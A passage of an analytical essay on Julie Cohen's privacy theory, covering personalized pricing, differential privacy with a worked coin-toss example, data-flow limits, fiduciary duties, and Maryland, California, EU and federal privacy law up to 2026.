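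Operational accountability also fits poorly with Cohen's narrow use of "affordance". It is a duty of organizations, so it resembles the confidentiality of the doctor's office more than the dividers on the bench. That does not make it a bad principle, but much of her theory rests on institutions as well as material design.

### When less personal decisions show more respect

Cohen rejects the common assumption among officials and firms that decisions about who gets credit, insurance or public benefits become fairer the more the decision-maker knows about an applicant. Her position is the most contestable implication of semantic discontinuity. Such decisions are actuarial, meaning they rest on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. Machine learning does not change that, because it also works by correlation. Her basic objection would apply even if the predictions were accurate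 and free of bias. She argues that a system that treats applicants as "collections of data points" objectifies them, even when it recommends leniency.

Cohen suggests that institutions can sometimes respect people more by making decisions about them in larger groups. She appeals to the rule of law, which requires rules to be general and like cases to be treated alike. If a lender divides its applicants so finely that no two are alike, the second requirement no longer constrains it.

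Cohen makes an exception for medical treatment, where she thinks the case for personalization is strong. A doctor who ignored a patient's allergies would not be respecting the patient. She thinks credit and disability benefits are different because they involve judgments about what people deserve. A lender might object that it judges only whether it will be repaid. Disability benefits are also a difficult example for her, since an agency that looked only at broad categories could turn away someone with a rare condition.

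An invented example shows who gains and who pays. Ana and Ben each want to borrow $1,000. Ana has a 2 percent chance of defaulting and Ben has a 10 percent chance, and the lender loses the whole sum on a default. Interest and running costs aside, it covers its expected losses by charging these fees in advance:

- Ana alone: 0.02 × $1,000 = $20
- Ben alone: 0.10 × $1,000 = $100
- Both at one price: ($20 + $100) ÷ 2 = $60 each

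The lender collects $120 either way. Under the single price, Ben pays $40 less and Ana pays $40 more, but neither has to give the lender the information it would need to tell them apart.

Ana can fairly complain that she is paying for Ben's risk. But Ben's $100 would also have reflected other people's conduct. Out of 100 borrowers like him, about 90 repay in full, and their fees cover the losses from the other ten. Personalized pricing still pools people, in smaller groups, so the disagreement is about how large the groups should be and who belongs in them. This weakens Ana's complaint but doesn't eliminate it, especially if she is a careful cleaner and Ben a careless lawyer, because the single price then transfers money from the poorer borrower to the richer one.

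The single price may not last, either. A rival that can tell the two apart could offer Ana a loan for a $30 fee. If she accepts, the first lender has only Ben left and needs $100 from him. To preserve the $60 price, a regulator would have to apply its rule to every lender, and even then Ana might decide not to borrow. Broad categories also have an ugly history. American lenders used to refuse mortgages across whole neighborhoods, often because black people lived there. Cohen wants "good-enough decision-making", but she gives no test for choosing acceptable categories.

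Her argument is also in tension with work she praises near the end of the article, in which the technology policy group Robinson + Yu, now called Upturn, explored new kinds of data that could help lower-income people without access to conventional credit show that they are creditworthy. Suppose that Ana and Ben both have low incomes and no credit history, so the lender refuses them both. New data might show that Ana is a safe borrower and get her a loan for a $20 fee, but only by distinguishing her more finely from Ben, who still gets nothing or pays $100. A lender could avoid the conflict by using the data only to decide whom to accept and then charging everyone it accepts the same fee. Ana and Ben would then both get loans for $60, though they would first have to disclose the data. Cohen does not propose this compromise or discuss the tension.

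### Is it still about privacy?

The theory now covers loan pricing and benefit rules, and a critic might say that it is no longer about privacy. Cohen accepts that her two principles also serve freedom of speech, association and thought, but says this is "not really an objection at all". Rights to health and literacy support many liberties at once, and she sees no reason why affordance-based rights should match older rights one to one. Communities as well as individuals can hold affordance-based rights.

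Other scholars have recently disputed whether privacy needs a distinct core. Their dispute is about a different theory, the 2006 taxonomy of privacy problems by the American law professor Daniel Solove. Solove had given up on finding a feature that all privacy problems share. He grouped them by family resemblance, an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that games resemble one another in many ways without all having one feature in common.

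Angel and Calo, in *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (2024), object that under this approach a problem counts as a privacy problem whenever the right people call it one. They think this makes conflicts harder to resolve. Developers who want to check a hiring system for bias may have to search through people's personal data, and if the bias and the search are both privacy problems, the concept doesn't help developers choose between them. Angel and Calo propose that a privacy problem must involve observation that exposes people to an unbalanced information relationship and leaves them vulnerable or powerless. They say they are not seeking a single definition, and they approvingly cite Cohen's 2013 article as an example of identifying privacy by its purpose instead.

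Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, replies that the word "observation" is undefined and, on a natural reading, leaves out the disclosure of secrets. He also denies that the label causes the difficulty, since free speech can conflict with free speech too, and people settle such conflicts by arguing about values. He says that Cohen and the others whom Angel and Calo cite explain why privacy is valuable rather than what it is, since many things besides privacy help people become themselves.

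That last point is a fair warning against defining privacy as whatever self-development requires, since good schools and free time would then count as privacy. It is less fair to Cohen, who says privacy is breathing room for managing boundaries. Solove's view of labels otherwise supports her reply, because a rule that keeps library records away from data brokers is no worse if it also protects freedom of thought.

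But Angel and Calo's worry about conflicts applies to Cohen's own two principles, operational accountability and semantic discontinuity. As she points out, auditing a lender for racial disparities requires data on race. Accountability is a reason to link those data to the loan records, while discontinuity is a reason to keep them apart. Cohen gives no rule for choosing between them.

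## Turning the theory into rules, 2019 to 2026

Part III of *Turning Privacy Inside Out* is about what lawmakers and engineers should do. Cohen wants to preserve gaps between information systems, but firms design their products to close those gaps, so she looks for limits that would apply regardless of what a firm or its users prefer.

### Low-flow and no-flow rules

Cohen wants to limit how much personal data can pass between devices and applications, much as a low-flow showerhead limits the water for everyone who uses it. Engineers would build these limits into the technology, and users could not negotiate them away. No-flow rules would stop some transfers altogether. She compares these rules to firewalls around critical computer systems and to border controls on farm imports that protect local habitats from invasive species.

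A fitness watch could be subject to both kinds of rule. Under a low-flow rule, the watch might keep a minute-by-minute record of its wearer's pulse but send the manufacturer only a weekly average. A no-flow rule might forbid the manufacturer to send a life insurer anything. The insurer could still try to estimate the wearer's health from other data, so Cohen adds that regulators would have to supervise how firms build and refine their predictive systems. She also wants to make collecting data more expensive, as governments have done with water.

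Cohen thinks interfaces should sometimes interrupt people on purpose. She draws on research into "seamful design", which makes the breaks in a system visible so that people notice how it works and can intervene. This seems less promising than the built-in limits, because people pay so little attention to cookie banners, whereas a limit inside the watch would work whether or not anyone noticed it.

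Cohen doubts that ethics codes will lead firms to adopt such designs. The codes are usually too vague for an engineer to build from, and an in-house board with the power to reject designs may simply set engineers against reviewers. Palantir, a data analytics company, appointed prominent privacy scholars to an advisory board, but Cohen could not tell whether the board had significantly changed the company's products, which let police monitor whole populations over long periods. Changing what engineers consider good design would take much longer, especially in an industry that profits from data.

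The article says little about how that business model arose. Cohen's book *Between Truth and Power* (2019) explains the political economy behind it, arguing that law helped firms treat personal data as a raw material that was theirs to take. In *What is Privacy?*, Hartzog (2021) cites the book for its account of data collection as resource extraction and the management of populations.

### Is this paternalistic?

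A wearer who wants to send her pulse to the insurer for a discount may find the no-flow rule paternalistic. Cohen replies that every design limits what people can choose. Products built for seamless data harvesting make people subject to the rhythms of the organizations that want their data, and products with deliberate gaps would disrupt those rhythms. She writes, "One design ethos is not self-evidently more paternalistic than the other."

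This shows that firms cannot present their own designs as neutral, but it doesn't fully answer the wearer's objection, because she cannot opt out of a ban the way she can refuse to buy a watch that collects a lot of data. A better answer is that her discount affects other people. Once healthy customers start sending in their pulse data, the insurer can treat anyone who doesn't as a probable risk and charge them more. A rule that protects those people restrains the wearer for their sake rather than her own, so it isn't paternalistic. This defense works well for insurance and credit, but less well if she only wants the manufacturer to write her a better training plan.

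### Differential privacy

Differential privacy seems to offer a way to interrupt data flows without banning them. It adds random noise so that results reveal little about whether any one person's data was included. Survey researchers used a simple version long before the term existed.

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever fallen behind on their rent. Each respondent tosses a coin in private. On heads, she answers truthfully. On tails, she tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. The chances of a reported "yes" are then:

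- If the true answer is yes: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 75 percent
- If the true answer is no: 0.50 × 0.50 = 25 percent

Someone who has fallen behind is three times as likely to report "yes" as someone who hasn't, and the reverse is true for "no". A number called epsilon measures the strength of the protection. In a survey like this one, changing a person's true answer can make any report at most e^epsilon times as likely. Here e^epsilon is 3, so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller epsilon means more privacy, and at zero the reports would contain no information about the true answers.

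Now suppose that 40 percent of respondents report "yes". If p is the share who have really fallen behind, then

0.40 = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.50p, so p = 0.30.

The researchers learn that about 30 percent of the group has fallen behind, but they remain unsure about each member. If they know nothing else about a woman who reports "yes", the chance that she has fallen behind is 0.75 × 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or about 56 percent. Asking her repeatedly weakens her protection. Ten answers with fresh tosses would raise the total epsilon to about 11, and the pattern would usually reveal whether she has fallen behind. The noise also makes the results less accurate. With 10,000 respondents, the estimate of 30 percent has a margin of error of about two percentage points, but with 100 respondents the margin is about 19 points.

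A charity could use the result to decide where to offer debt advice, but a letting agency could use it to demand larger deposits from everyone in the district, including people who never took the survey. The grocery chain that estimated a shopper's pregnancy could have used coin tosses to randomize its other customers' answers and still reached roughly the same estimate. This is why Cohen says that differential privacy is "not a magic bullet". She thinks its practitioners sometimes seem reluctant to admit that studying the causes of disease differs from refining psychological targeting, though the same technique can serve both.

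Cohen also points out that differential privacy fails where apps connect to platforms and where people use their devices. A map app, for example, cannot give useful directions if the user's location is randomized. Even if the law required differential privacy everywhere, she would want fixed limits on what such apps can pass on.

### New tools for regulators

In *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (2021), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Cohen criticizes the privacy bills before the previous Congress. Most gave consumers rights over their data that they could waive by opting in or failing to opt out. She objects that such rights operate one person at a time and after the fact. Users with a privacy dashboard choose among options the firm designed, and they cannot change the arrangements that move their data between companies. If they withdraw consent,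 it is unclear what should happen to models already trained on their data.

Some reformers hope data cooperatives will give users more power. Cohen knew of no existing examples and doubted they would work at scale, because communities manage shared resources best when they are small, their members are similar, and the resource has clear boundaries. Her doubts make it harder to picture how people would get the collective say she favored in 2019, and the essay leaves most of the work to public agencies.

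Those agencies would need more than the power to write rules and bring lawsuits. Cohen suggests borrowing design requirements, audits and stress tests from financial regulation. Bank regulators use stress tests to estimate whether a bank would survive a deep recession. Cohen does not design an equivalent for privacy, but a regulator might open a thousand test accounts on a video app, have each linger on dieting clips, and measure how quickly such clips fill the feed. This would provide direct evidence of modulation, which records of users' consent cannot. The tests would need public supervision, since Cohen thinks regulators already rely too much on private auditors.

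Cohen also wants stronger enforcement. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of user data after the scandal involving the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, a sum she equates with only a month's earnings. She would make large platforms act as gatekeepers, for example by enforcing standards for the data-collecting code they supply to app developers, who often don't understand what it transmits. Firms that broke the rules would have to give up the resulting profits, a remedy known as disgorgement, and some of the money would pay for oversight. Regulators would have to work out how much of a firm's profit came from the violation, which could be difficult if its models were also trained on lawful data.

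Cohen would also make executives personally liable. She considers criminal penalties for deliberate violations, but because intent is hard to prove inside a corporation, she prefers penalties on the wealth that executives gain from surveillance abuses, even without proof that they knew of a particular violation. These penalties would give founders a strong reason to care about compliance, but she does not say how they would apply to an executive who had tried in good faith to comply.

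### Should firms owe their users loyalty?

Several scholars want companies that hold personal data to owe their users fiduciary duties, like those that require lawyers and trustees to put the people they serve ahead of themselves. Cohen thinks this focus on the relationship between users and companies is too general to help. She trusts her desk chair not to collapse, but if it did, lawyers would find it more useful to discuss material tolerances and manufacturing specifications than her relationship with the manufacturer. She argues that an online platform's relationship with its users is also a mass-market product, so the law should regulate its design.

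Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, defend the approach that Cohen criticizes. They would forbid firms to design tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Their reply to the charge of vagueness applies to Cohen, though they do not single her out. They argue that negligence is a vague standard too, and that its flexibility let courts apply it to new inventions such as cars. Firms that are unsure what the duty forbids may also act more cautiously, and court decisions gradually turn a general standard into more specific rules.

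In a second article, *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (2022), Hartzog and Richards respond to critics who say that fiduciary models would fail at the scale of a platform. They propose supplementing the general duty of loyalty with specific rules in five areas, including data collection and personalization. In *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (2023), Richards, Hartzog and Francis put both the duty and the rules into a model statute.

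This brings them much closer to Cohen, and her chair example supports their argument. Under American law, manufacturers must meet particular safety standards and also have a general duty not to sell dangerously defective products, which matters when a chair fails in a way that no standard covers.

A duty of loyalty is less useful to people outside the relationship. Richards and Hartzog accept that a duty based on trust would miss many data brokers. They would rely on data protection law and on contracts that bind each new recipient of the data. But neither would necessarily help a shopper whom a firm profiles using what it learned from other people.

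### Maryland and California

Legislators have many sources besides Cohen, but her distinction between individual control and limits on systems is useful for comparing their laws. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act took effect on October 1, 2025. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland*, a business may collect only the data that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product the consumer has requested. It may collect sensitive data, such as precise location, health information and immigration status, only when strictly necessary, and may not sell them. Bloomberg Law's *Maryland Ban on Personal Data Sales Creates Stricter Compliance* (2025) adds that consent does not lift the ban. The ban is therefore a no-flow rule, and the limits on collection resemble low-flow rules.

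These limits leave firms some room. Businesses may judge what is necessary by what a reasonable consumer would expect, and they can shape those expectations, as Facebook did in Canada. A video app could argue that its users requested a personalized feed and that it must log every pause to provide one. The act also exempts many financial institutions, so it would do little about the loan pricing that worries Cohen. And it excludes de-identified data, which could leave a firm free to use group statistics like those from the rent survey.

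Maryland also gives consumers the usual rights to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of some uses. In its *OAG Privacy Legislation Enforcement Status Report* (2025), the attorney general's office described the act as giving consumers "greater control over their personal data".

In the same report, the office warned that it had no technologists and only one attorney with the expertise to run privacy investigations, who could work on them only part of the time. Connecticut had six attorneys and a technical expert. Maryland's office had requested four more staff as a bare minimum, but the legislature provided no extra money. The office therefore expected to conduct few or no investigations on its own initiative, although it acknowledged that consumers rarely notice privacy violations.

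In August 2026, civil rights and privacy organizations tried to fill the gap by filing a complaint that accused seven companies of violating the act (CBS News, *Coalition alleges companies are violating Maryland's new data privacy law*, 2026). Advocates also alleged that data brokers were illegally selling data to police and federal immigration agencies (Joffe-Block, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*, 2026). The act does not bind government agencies, so the case would have to be against the brokers.

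These allegations do not show whether businesses now collect less data, and the act has had little time to change what they do. The act does not apply to data processing before April 1, 2026, according to Burstein and Del Priore (2025) in *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland's Comprehensive Privacy Law (MODPA)*. Until April 2027, the attorney general must consider giving accused businesses 60 days to correct a violation.

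California's rules on automated decisions rely more on individuals. The state's privacy agency finalized them in September 2025 and gave businesses already using such systems until January 1, 2027 to comply, so the effects of full compliance are not yet known. The rules cover systems that replace or substantially replace human judgment in important decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care. A business must notify people before it uses such a system and explain the system's logic and results on request. It must often let people opt out too, though in many cases it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead.

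A tenant who opts out of a landlord's screening software may be treated more fairly, but the software will still score everyone else. California's rules on automated decisions mostly give people information and a chance to object, while Maryland forbids some data sales even when the consumer agrees. The two states' approaches overlap in part, because California also requires risk assessments and has a general rule against disproportionate data collection.

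### Europe and Congress

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems more directly. For high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, it will require developers to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. This is close to what Cohen wanted in 2021, except that many developers may assess their own compliance. The act also lets developers process sensitive data to detect bias, subject to safeguards. Within those limits, it favors accountability over separation in the conflict about racial data that Cohen left unresolved.

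An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed companies' high-risk duties under the act to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Some of the act's bans have applied since February 2025. One is a no-flow rule that forbids companies to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security camera footage.

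Richards and colleagues based their model statute partly on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 congressional bill that set strict limits on data collection under the heading "Duty of Loyalty". The bill got through committee but did not become law.

The Republican SECURE Data Act, which a House subcommittee debated on June 3, 2026, would replace 22 state laws with a national standard. Supporters said this would help small businesses, while critics said it would weaken stronger state protections (IANS, *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection*, 2026). If the bill passed in that form, it could remove Maryland's limits before anyone learned how well they work. Later in June, House negotiators agreed to include privacy and data broker provisions in a children's online safety bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill*, 2026). By September,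 the compliance company Captain Compliance had counted 49 federal privacy bills (*Federal privacy legislation in 2026*, 2026), but the country still had no general federal privacy law.

### Cost and free speech

Mandatory limits can deprive people of services they like. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) estimated that Europe's GDPR drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate of new releases. The GDPR combines limits with consent rules and individual rights, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of limits, but it makes it hard to assume that the losses from limits alone would be small.

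Advertising also pays for many services that people use without charge. Richards and Hartzog accept that targeted advertising could not continue in its present form under a duty of loyalty. If their proposal ended the markets in which platforms serve both users and advertisers, they write, "so be it". That outcome would be easier to accept for people who can afford subscriptions. Cohen, too, would limit convenience without working out who would lose most.

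Limits on data may also conflict with freedom of speech in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. Vermont had allowed others, such as researchers, to use the same records, and the Court objected that the state was singling out particular speakers and messages. It suggested that a law allowing disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances would be different. Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data may therefore be easier to defend than a law that allowed sales to epidemiologists but not to marketers, though Cohen thinks the difference between those uses matters a great deal.
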